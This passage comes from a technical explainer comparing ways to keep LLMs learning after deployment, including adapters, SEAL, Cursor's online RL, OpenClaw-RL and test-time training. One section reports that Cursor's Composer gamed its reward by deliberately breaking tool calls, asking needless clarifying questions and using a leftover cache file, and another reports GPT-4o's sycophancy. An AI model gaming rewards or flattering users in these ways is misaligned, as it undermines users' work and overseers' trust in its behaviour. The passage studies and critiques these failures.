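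The adapter was most useful when the history contained nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 least relevant items in each user's history and had the model predict which paper a researcher would cite. Retrieval's accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the adapter's stayed at 68.3%. The developer's naming rule is a similar case, because a search may miss it. But *PLUME* (2026) reports that OPPU's accuracy drops significantly at lower ranks, which limits how far a provider can shrink the adapters.

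In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) compared an adapter with retrieval on the long conversations in LoCoMo. Their system, CLAM, uses a hypernetwork to turn a series of conversations into one fixed-size adapter without any per-user gradient steps. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter alone answered 22.0% of the questions, retrieval alone 40.6% and the two together 51.6%. The adapter helped most where retrieval had missed the right passage, but on two of three models it still added about five points when the right passages were in the context.

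Suri and Manocha conclude that the weights hold information that retrieval can't supply. But some of the gain may come from the part of each adapter that is the same for every conversation, which may just make the model better at answering questions about conversations. Their ablations include a random adapter but not one made from another user's conversations, which would have separated the two effects.

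They also tested methods that train an adapter on the conversation. One of them first has the model write its own training data, much as Dennis and colleagues do. It scored only 10.0% with Qwen3-4B, but it took an average of 31 gradient steps, compared with about 18,000 in the overnight runs, so the result is weak evidence about what longer training would achieve. Stacking one Doc-to-LoRA adapter for each session scored even lower, at 4.4% at best, which suggests that adding one for each of the developer's days may also work poorly.

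Facts that change are another difficulty. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, retrieval alone answered 62.1% of the questions about updated facts with each of the three models. Adding CLAM's adapter lowered the score to 51.7% and 55.2% with two of the models and raised it to 69.0% with the third. There were only about 30 such questions, but if the team moves Redis to another port, an adapter trained on the old port could make the model more likely to give the outdated answer.

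Dennis and colleagues asked only about facts that the conversations contained. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, also asked about facts that the users had never mentioned. Deng trained a separate Qwen3-4B adapter on the raw history of each of 50 invented users. When a fact was missing, the models with adapters answered that it was missing only 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for retrieval. If the developer asked for the port of a database that had never come up, a model with such an adapter would probably invent a port number.

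Part of the difference arose because only the retrieval system was prompted to admit when something hadn't come up. Giving the adapters the same prompt raised their score to 53.3%. On facts that users had mentioned, the adapters scored 73.7% against retrieval's 35.3% in the results table, although the introduction puts the adapters' figure at 56.3%. The adapters were also much better than retrieval at predicting how a user would continue a text, but this advantage disappeared with a Llama model. Adding questions about unmentioned facts to the nightly dialogues might reduce the invented answers, but nobody tried this in these experiments.

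Deng's adapters also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. On a task with real product reviews, the model with these adapters predicted the right star rating 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%. About a fifth of its answers weren't in the required format. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure general knowledge, coding ability or whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

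### What a night of training costs

A training run took 1.5 hours on an A100 and 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $5 per user per night on a rented A100. At $2 an hour, the GPU costs $3. That leaves $2 for everything else, which looks low because 1.8 million tokens of dialogue would cost $27 at Claude Sonnet 4's price of $15 per million output tokens. The program could save most of that $27 by keeping the dialogues from earlier nights and having a cheaper model write the new ones.

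Training time also grows with the user's history. The researchers trained a fresh adapter each time they added a conversation, using facts from all the conversations so far. This prevents new training from overwriting old knowledge, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but they never tested whether one adapter can keep learning night after night. Their 1.5 hours of training covered four conversations, or about 22 minutes for each day of history. At that rate, training a fresh adapter on an A100 would take eight hours after 21 working days and 47 hours after six months. On the home graphics card, training on just four days of history already takes all night.

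How soon $5 of training pays for itself depends on what it replaces. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of 20 cents per million cached tokens, resending the developer's 60,000-token day costs 1.2 cents per request:

$5 ÷ (60,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000) = 417 requests

At 100 requests a day, that is a little over four days. At the earlier price of $1.00 per million cached tokens, 83 requests would have been enough.

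Because the program trains every night, daily costs are a better comparison. Each day of history kept in the context costs $1.20 a day in cache reads, plus 48 cents to reprocess it each morning after the cache has expired. Training the adapter for $5 a night is therefore cheaper once the context holds three days of conversation. After that, each further day of history adds $1.68 to the daily cost of the context and about 75 cents of GPU time to the nightly cost of the adapter.

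Few developers would resend everything, however. A 15,000-token list of facts from four days of work costs 0.3 cents per request to read from the cache, so training would take 1,667 requests to pay for itself. The calculation also mixes two kinds of model, because the cached price is for a large commercial model and the $5 training cost is for a small open one. On a fully used H200, Qwen3-8B produces a million tokens for about $1.16 with the full day in its context and 4 cents with an adapter and a short chat. At that saving, the developer would need to generate about 4.5 million tokens to recover the $5. Even if the model wrote all 600 tokens that each request adds, that would take 7,500 requests, or 75 working days. The saving per request is so small that an adapter for a small model is worth training only if it retains information beyond what the context window can hold.

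### SEAL learns to write its own training data

Dennis and colleagues wrote their dialogues with a fixed prompt. A model could instead learn which restatements of a text are most useful for training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that learns this by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications. A program trains a temporary adapter on that list, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The reward depends on how well it does:

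reward = accuracy on the questions after training on the list

In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The program trained three adapters on each list, using different random seeds, and kept the list with the best average score for each passage. It then fine-tuned the model on those 50 lists so that it would write more like them. After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on new passages, training on one passage at a time and on 200 passages in a single run.

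| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL's list | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, which supports the decision by Dennis and colleagues to rely on restatements. The experiment by Zweiger and colleagues is also closer to Dennis's case than the biography experiments are, because it trained LoRA adapters on a finished model. After practice, a model with seven billion weights wrote slightly better training material than GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Part of the improvement came from more detailed lists, and asking for longer lists also helped.

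The same approach can choose the training settings. On visual puzzles, a Llama model with one billion weights learned to pick the learning rate, the number of passes and how to vary the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because they knew training could solve them.

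Each round required 750 training runs, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs, or $24 at $2 per GPU-hour. A provider would pay this only once for each base model, since the model can then write lists for any text. A bigger obstacle is that computing the reward requires questions with known answers, which the developer's conversations don't include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the text is still in its context.

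SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When it updated a model on one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The reward depended only on the current passage, so it did not train the model to write data that would preserve anything else.

### SCoL chooses which layers to change

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added forgetting to the reward. Their system, SCoL, doesn't write the training text, which comes from a frozen SEAL model. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and names up to ten of its own 28 layers, and the program trains adapters on those layers only. It then merges the adapters into the model's weights and moves on to the next passage. The reward after passage t is

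reward = aₜ − λ × average over earlier passages s of (bₛ − aₛ)

Here aₜ is the accuracy on questions about the new passage, bₛ is the accuracy on passage s just after the model learned it, and aₛ is the accuracy on that passage now. The weight on forgetting, λ, is 1 in the main experiments. Suppose one choice of layers gives 40% on the new passage but lowers the average on earlier ones by 10 points, for a reward of 0.30. Another choice that gives 36% and causes no forgetting has a higher reward, 0.36.

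During training, the program tries ten choices for each passage and keeps the best. After 50 passages, it returns to the starting weights and trains that model to prefer the choices that earned higher rewards. A round takes about 4.3 hours. The program has to process the passages one at a time, because each update changes the model that makes the next choice.

Wang and colleagues then gave each method 100 new passages in sequence. They measured accuracy on each passage right after the update and accuracy on all the earlier passages at the end.

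| Method | Immediately after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL, forgetting not in the reward | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL, full reward | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL, but after 100 updates it still answered fewer questions about the passages than the untouched model. Learning which layers to change mainly helped the model learn each new passage better. It did little to reduce forgetting, since always changing the last ten layers preserved almost as much. Longer training might not improve the choices, because after four rounds the model produced only 5 to 33 different lists of layers for 100 passages, depending on the reward.

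The collapse of sequential SEAL may explain why Dennis and colleagues start each adapter from scratch. But training on everything together doesn't always work well either. Wang and colleagues got only 26.5% when they trained one adapter on all 100 passages, whereas Zweiger and colleagues reached 43.8% with 200. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used one list of implications per passage instead of five, although the two experiments also differed in other settings.

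Merging every update into the weights would also require a separate copy of the model for each user, which costs much more to serve than an adapter.

Wang and colleagues also built a version of SCoL for text that comes without questions. It rewards an update for making the new text more probable and penalises it for making earlier texts less probable. They split long documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens, trained on the pieces in order and asked one question at the end. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the model with the full document in its context. There were only 40 documents, so the difference is less than two questions. On documents twice as long, SCoL scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning and 41.5% for an adapter trained on the whole document together.

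This version would suit the developer's conversations, which have no questions attached, but its reward measures how well the model can reproduce a text. The models that learned a single biography of each person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered fewer than one question in ten. The port number is also only a few tokens among 60,000, so an update can score well without the model having learned it.

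## Retraining on live conversations: Cursor's shared model and OpenClaw-RL's personal ones

The developer's conversations contain reactions to the assistant's work, but not the questions with known answers that SEAL's reward needed. The developer keeps a suggested function or deletes it, thanks the assistant or repeats the request more firmly, and runs tests that pass or fail. A provider can score these reactions and use reinforcement learning to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, does this for one model that serves all its customers. OpenClaw-RL, a research system, does it for personal assistants and can train a separate model for each user.

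### From a keystroke to a gradient step

Cursor started with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and inserts it when the programmer presses the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

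0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes no suggestion when the chance is below 25%, although nobody has trained it to estimate that chance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

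The training program can't calculate how a programmer's decision would change if a weight went up a little. Policy gradient methods get around this by adjusting the probability of whatever the model did, in proportion to the reward it received:

gradient = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the model's action)

The model picks its actions partly at random, so it tries different ones in similar situations. Gradient updates then make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

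The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being updated, which is what on-policy means. Suppose the old model often suggested long comments that programmers rejected. One update removes most of them, but the old data still contain thousands of rejections. Further training on those data would keep discouraging comments until the model left out ones that people want. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab would handle 25 to 33 million in that time.

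The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of requests didn't change, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. RLinf's editor plug-in reports a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But RLinf didn't have enough users, so in the experiment another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, passing the 6.5 of a version with 32 billion weights. However, the small model had been trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's scores, so its lead doesn't show that programmers would accept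 more of its suggestions.

### A new model for everyone every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extended the method to Composer, Cursor's model for longer jobs, which edits files and runs commands by itself. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens of use from the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
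2. A training program calculates from the rewards how to change the weights, and it updates all of them.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its regression tests, which check that nothing important has become worse. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to its customers.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This live training supplements ordinary training in simulated coding sessions, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the results is much harder. Live training uses real people instead.

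Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, which would take about 16 terabytes of memory to train. Training it for a single developer would be too expensive, but Cursor can divide the cost among all its customers. The customers still share one set of weights, so Cursor can batch their requests as before. Each release makes the saved KV caches obsolete, but this matters little if most of them would have expired within the hour.

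Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before users got their results fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from real people doing their own work, which is rare in research on continual learning. They are hard to interpret without the starting rates and the number of users. Part of the reward also comes from the model's edits, so the test partly measures what the training optimised.

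Programmers' reactions are noisy, because they may delete a good edit after a change of plan. Jackson and colleagues therefore need large batches even when the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the current model. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of exaggerating a behaviour past the point where it helps. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor keeps the data even closer to the current model by loading new weights partway through an attempt.

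If our developer were a Cursor customer, this training would hardly ever teach Composer the port of the Redis server. With two billion tokens in a cycle, the developer's whole day would make up one part in 33,000. The reward also does little to encourage memorising the number. As long as the morning's remark is in the context, Composer can write 6380 and get the reward without having the port in its weights, and for other customers the standard port, 6379, is usually right. The training teaches Composer what users in general prefer. If most of them keep code that follows the conventions of the surrounding files, Composer may get better at following conventions, and the developer would see more snake_case.

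Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. At 60,000 tokens per person per day, a company with 1,000 developers would need 33 working days to produce two billion tokens, so its model would improve about every seven weeks instead of every five hours. Longer tasks will also slow the feedback. Users now usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but when an agent works in the background for several hours, they can react only at the end. That later reaction is more informative because the user is judging finished work.

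### How Composer gamed its reward

Reinforcement learning increases whatever earns reward, including behaviour that the designers didn't intend. Composer found two such loopholes in live use.

One loophole involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to produce one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Under the simplified reward for Tab, for example, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, whereas a discarded example brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

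The other loophole was that Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward function to stop the decline. Tab can also avoid a penalty by suggesting nothing, but a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, while someone who has asked Composer for an edit still has to wait for it.

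Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which shows the company what to fix. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But both loopholes existed because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often the model made edits. Users' annoyance therefore helps only if the company measures it or an employee notices it.

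Simulated training also has loopholes, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported in May 2026. In some exercises, Composer had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a project. The model found a leftover cache file from a Python tool and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Doing the same in a customer's project would be resourceful. This supports Jackson and colleagues on one point, since real work has fewer hidden answers that a model isn't supposed to find.

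SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. At the end of November it renamed the product Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In early December, Cursor's *Composer* product page still offered Composer 2.5 and listed the announcement of real-time reinforcement learning.

### Two signals from one correction

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, connect it to a server that trains the model while people use it. Four processes run separately:

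- The environment is the user's own computer, which sends requests to the server.
- The serving process answers the requests.
- The judging process examines what happened after each answer.
- The training process updates the weights.

The model can answer the developer's next request while the judge is still scoring the previous answer and the training program is working on an earlier batch. The serving process switches to new weights only at fixed points, so users don't wait for training and always talk to a consistent version. The server also excludes background requests, such as those for organising the assistant's notes, from the training data.

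The judge is a language model that reads the assistant's answer and the user message or tool output that followed, then produces up to two signals. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1. If the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, the score is −1. If the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool runs without an error, it is +1. Unclear reactions get 0.

The directive signal carries more information but is available less often. If the reaction contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The program adds the hint to the original request and has a copy of the model, the teacher, calculate how probable each token of the answer would have been with the hint in view. This is context distillation again, except that the text in the teacher's context is a hint and the student wrote the answer. The training loss adds the two parts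 with equal weight:

loss = evaluative loss + directive loss

Suppose the assistant writes a function called loadUsers and the developer replies, "We use snake_case in this project." The judge scores the answer −1 and writes the hint "Name functions in snake_case." In the invented example used earlier for context distillation, the student gives load_users a probability of 30% and loadUsers 60% without the hint. With the hint, the teacher gives them 90% and 5%.

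The evaluative part pushes down every token the assistant wrote by the same amount. The directive part applies only to the student's four most likely tokens at each position. For each, it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, limits the result to between −1 and +1, and multiplies it by the student's probability. (This assumes that the student's four most likely tokens account for nearly all of its probability.) For load_users, ln(0.90 / 0.30) is 1.10, which is limited to 1, so the push is 0.30. For loadUsers, ln(0.05 / 0.60) is −2.48, which is limited to −1, so the push is −0.60.

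| Token | Evaluative push | Directive push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| loadUsers, which the assistant wrote | −1 | −0.60 | −1.60 |
| load_users, which it should have written | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| The opening bracket after the name | −1 | About 0 | About −1 |

The bracket was correct, but the evaluative part penalizes it along with the rest of the answer. Over many answers this should largely cancel out, because good answers contain brackets too. The directive part locates the mistake immediately and also identifies the better name. When Wang and colleagues compared only the token the model had written, and not the alternatives, the model took three times as many sessions to learn the users' preferences.

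The same arithmetic works poorly for the port number. Suppose in a later session the assistant writes 6379, and the developer replies that Redis is on 6380. With the correction as a hint, the teacher gives the 8 a probability near 100%, but the student gives it only 2%. Capping the push towards the 8 at 1 and multiplying it by 2% leaves 0.02. If the 8 isn't among the student's four most likely tokens, the update doesn't push towards it at all. The model becomes less likely to write the 7 but learns little about what to write instead. These restrictions keep training stable, which suits preferences between things the model already does, but they make it harder to learn an unexpected fact.

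A correction also doesn't always show how widely it applies. The developer's rule may apply to the project's Python code but not its JavaScript. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change. The hint in the example doesn't mention JavaScript, and repeated updates could extend the habit to the JavaScript code.

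Cursor now uses the same kind of hint. If Composer 2.5 calls a nonexistent tool partway through a long simulated session, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and uses the resulting probabilities as the teacher's. It applies the correction only to that turn, because a single score for hundreds of tool calls would barely reflect the mistake.

### How quickly simulated users got what they wanted

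Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL with a Qwen3 model of four billion weights. A larger Qwen3 model played three users who worked on school mathematics problems:

- A student wanted answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, with no bold text or numbered lists.
- A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens.
- A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!".

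Each session began with a fixed message that didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the model's first answer to satisfy the user in three sessions in a row. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, two memory systems that don't change the model's weights. The table gives the average number of sessions over five runs.

| Method | Three users together | Each user separately |
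|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figure of 10.3 sessions is for three users sharing one model. Users with a model of their own, the usual meaning of "personal", needed 15.0 sessions, about the same as with the memory systems. For the student, Mem0 was clearly faster, at 13.4 sessions compared with 19.2. Trained weights take up no room in the context, but a memory system can also store the developer's port number, as text that is easy to correct.

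Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three preferences are related. It may also have helped because three people produce training data faster than one, and the program starts an update after every 16 samples. Either way, sharing worked because the users gave the model different tasks, so the request showed whether the answer should be detailed or friendly. If two developers both asked for a function that loads the user table, but one preferred snake_case and the other camelCase, their conversations would push the shared weights in opposite directions.

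The experiment used eight GPUs: four for training, two for serving and two for the judge. At $2 per GPU-hour, an eight-hour working day would cost $128, compared with the $5 a night that Dennis and colleagues estimated for training an adapter. Wang and colleagues didn't design the set-up to save money, and one person would leave most of it idle. A provider would have to share it among many users to make this kind of personal training affordable.

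The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from. Each had one fixed preference that a simple rule could check, and was instructed to ask for a rewrite whenever an answer fell short. A real developer might fix the function name without saying anything, or might prefer short answers on busy days and long ones otherwise. The number of sessions doesn't show whether the mathematics stayed correct, or what months of such updates would do to the model. Wang and colleagues warn about malicious feedback and about private information in the weights.

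Some evidence from real conversations comes from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), whose method leaves out the judge and gives the teacher the user's next message directly. If someone asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence, the reply "I said YES or NO only" makes the teacher assign the extra words a low probability, and training makes the model less likely to write them. If the next message is about something else, the teacher's probabilities barely differ from the student's, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

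They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and four other scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the gains were smaller, and the score for difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the minority of conversations in which people object to something. The method worked even though the data weren't on-policy, since the answers came from older OpenAI models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers was harmful. It halved the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on a test of general helpfulness, from 37.9% to 18.9%.

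These gains apply to everyone who uses the model. For personal preferences, Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop, in which a model learns from written feedback without scores and is then redeployed to collect better experience.

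### When thanks don't mean success

OpenClaw-RL's judge gives +1 when the user says thanks or moves on. But people often thank an assistant that has failed, and the developer may thank it for a function before running the tests. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how such judging mistakes affect a model over time. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and trained an adapter every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. They included 127 runs, some a year long.

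Most of the runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a simulated customer asked for. When Kongsilp accepted attempts based on their true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts and also received the customer's reaction, its score improved for about six days, had returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

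Kongsilp then used a separate model with frozen weights as a judge to read the customers' reactions. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of these runs, the judge had accepted one to three attempts in which the assistant bought nothing and the customer thanked it warmly for trying. The first night had so few lessons that these failures made up much of the training data. The adapter learned not to buy anything, and every later attempt failed.

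An improved judge first decided whether the customer had expressed a clear opinion of the result. With this judge, four of five runs reached scores of 53 to 60 by day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were correct. The stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline. A larger judge would not necessarily read politeness better. When shown polite complaints, even a model with 32 billion weights mistook about half of them for approval.

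A judge can't get information from users that they don't have. In a second set of experiments, the model worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether it had changed their bookings. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%.

These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A larger model may be harder to damage with one bad night of training. But users who can't check the result are a problem for any model, which is a reason to prefer Cursor's approach of measuring whether an edit stays in the code. A developer may thank the assistant for a function, then delete it hours later when the tests fail. Kongsilp similarly suggests learning from what people do, such as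 returning a product, because politeness affects what they say more than what they do.

### What users approve of may be bad for them

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. User feedback had helped to shape the update, although it was an ordinary release and not part of a system that retrained itself every few hours.

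OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training combined several rewards, for example for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

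The checks before the release didn't stop it. The automatic tests looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The flattering answers weaken Cursor's argument that a reward which captures what users want must produce a better model. People liked those answers when they rated them, but may have been worse off for following the advice. An A/B test that measures approval can't detect this, because it measures the same thing as the reward, in the same people. The risk is smaller in coding, since flattery won't make a failing test pass, but a model could still reduce dissatisfied follow-up messages by sounding more confident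 than it should.

Because everyone used the same weights, the mistake also reached every user at once. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and no single default personality could suit them all. Personal models would limit the damage to one person, but they might then learn only from that person's approval, with no other users' feedback to balance it. An assistant trained for OpenClaw-RL's simulated teacher included "Brilliant work!" and several emoji in its comments on one correct answer. The teacher had asked for exactly this, but it may not be what a student needs.

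Shared weights did make the mistake easy to reverse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, the company changed the instructions in the model's context, which immediately removed much of the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the older weights, which took about 24 hours.

At Cursor's pace, a company could release nine more versions in the two days it took OpenAI to recognise the problem. Each would learn from conversations with the one before, so a small shift towards flattery could grow before anyone noticed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let its testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. A company that releases a new model every five hours can't give expert testers much time with each version, so it would have to either slow down or turn their concerns into automatic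 tests.

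## Updating the weights while the model reads

Cursor needs about five hours to turn conversations into a new model. Test-time training does it within a conversation, often after every few hundred or thousand tokens. It needs no judge or practice dialogues, because the text itself supplies the right answers: each token is the correct prediction from the ones before it. The program repeats four steps:

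1. The model reads a block of text and predicts each of its tokens.
2. The program computes the loss on those predictions.
3. It takes a gradient step on some of the weights.
4. The model reads the next block with the changed weights.

If the developer's morning code is full of names like load_users and parse_config, each weight update makes underscores a little more probable. By the afternoon, the model may predict them even though that code has left its context window.

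### Dynamic evaluation and Gwern's personal models

The older form of this loop is dynamic evaluation, which continues training a finished model on the text it is being tested on. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) traces the method to a 2010 proposal by Mikolov and colleagues, who took a gradient step at every token.

In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) tested Transformers with up to a billion weights on 100 books in sequence. Dynamic evaluation lowered the total loss by 1.3% when the weights carried over from book to book, and by 2.0% when the researchers restored the original weights before each book. Early in a new book, the model that had kept its updates often did worse than one whose weights had never changed.

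On current models the gains are larger, but they don't extend to remembering details. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) updated the weights once every 128 tokens and let the models see only the last 2,000 tokens. This lowered Qwen3-1.7B's loss on all 98 books, by 7% on average. On RULER, a set of tests that mostly ask for details hidden in long texts, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with a whole 4,000-token text in view. With only the second half in view, it scored 32%, or 31% if its weights had first been updated on the whole text. Saka concludes that the updates had taught the model vocabulary and style.

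In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) wants to use dynamic evaluation to give each person a lasting model that trains continuously on their messages, files and corrections, and learns to imitate their values and judgement. Gwern objects that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is lost when the session ends. The training would take at least three times as much computation as ordinary use, because working backwards through the network to get the gradient takes about twice as much as the prediction. Gwern considers $1,000 a month a reasonable price to aim for at first.

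Saka's results suggest that such a model would learn to sound like its owner long before it learned what the owner knows. Gwern expects something similar, and proposes that the model write commentary on the raw text and paraphrases of it for further training, much as Dennis and colleagues did with their dialogues. The essay describes a plan, and the prototype based on Gwern's own writing has not yet been built.

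### How TTT-E2E prepares a model to learn

Dynamic evaluation applies gradient steps to a model that was originally trained to predict well with its weights as they are, not to improve quickly when they are updated. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA, Stanford and other institutions, train a model for that quick improvement. Their method, TTT-E2E, has two loops.

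The inner loop is the four steps above. If Lᵢ is the average loss on block i, then

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − learning rate × gradient of Lᵢ at Wᵢ₋₁

The outer loop runs only during the original training and chooses the starting weights W₀. Ordinary training would minimise L₁(W₀) + L₂(W₀) + L₃(W₀) and so on, with the same weights for every block. TTT-E2E minimises

L₁(W₀) + L₂(W₁) + L₃(W₂) + …

Each block's loss now depends on W₀ through all the inner steps before it. To improve W₀, the training program has to compute how changing these starting weights would alter those steps, which requires taking gradients of gradients.

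A toy experiment shows how much the outer loop matters. Tandon and colleagues removed the attention layers from a small Transformer, so it could see only the current token when predicting the next one. Dynamic evaluation hardly improved its predictions. When the model started from weights trained by the outer loop and took a gradient step after every token, it predicted 128-token texts almost as well as a model with attention.

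The full method keeps attention but limits it to the last 8,000 tokens, and updates the weights after each block of 1,000 tokens. The attention window has to be at least as long as a block, since the weights hold no information about a block until the model has finished reading it. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network are updated, because updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated layer is paired with a fixed one, which protects what the model learned before release.

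The number of layers that update determines how much the model can carry forward. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as the text grew. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was hardly any better.

### Loss, speed and a hidden passkey

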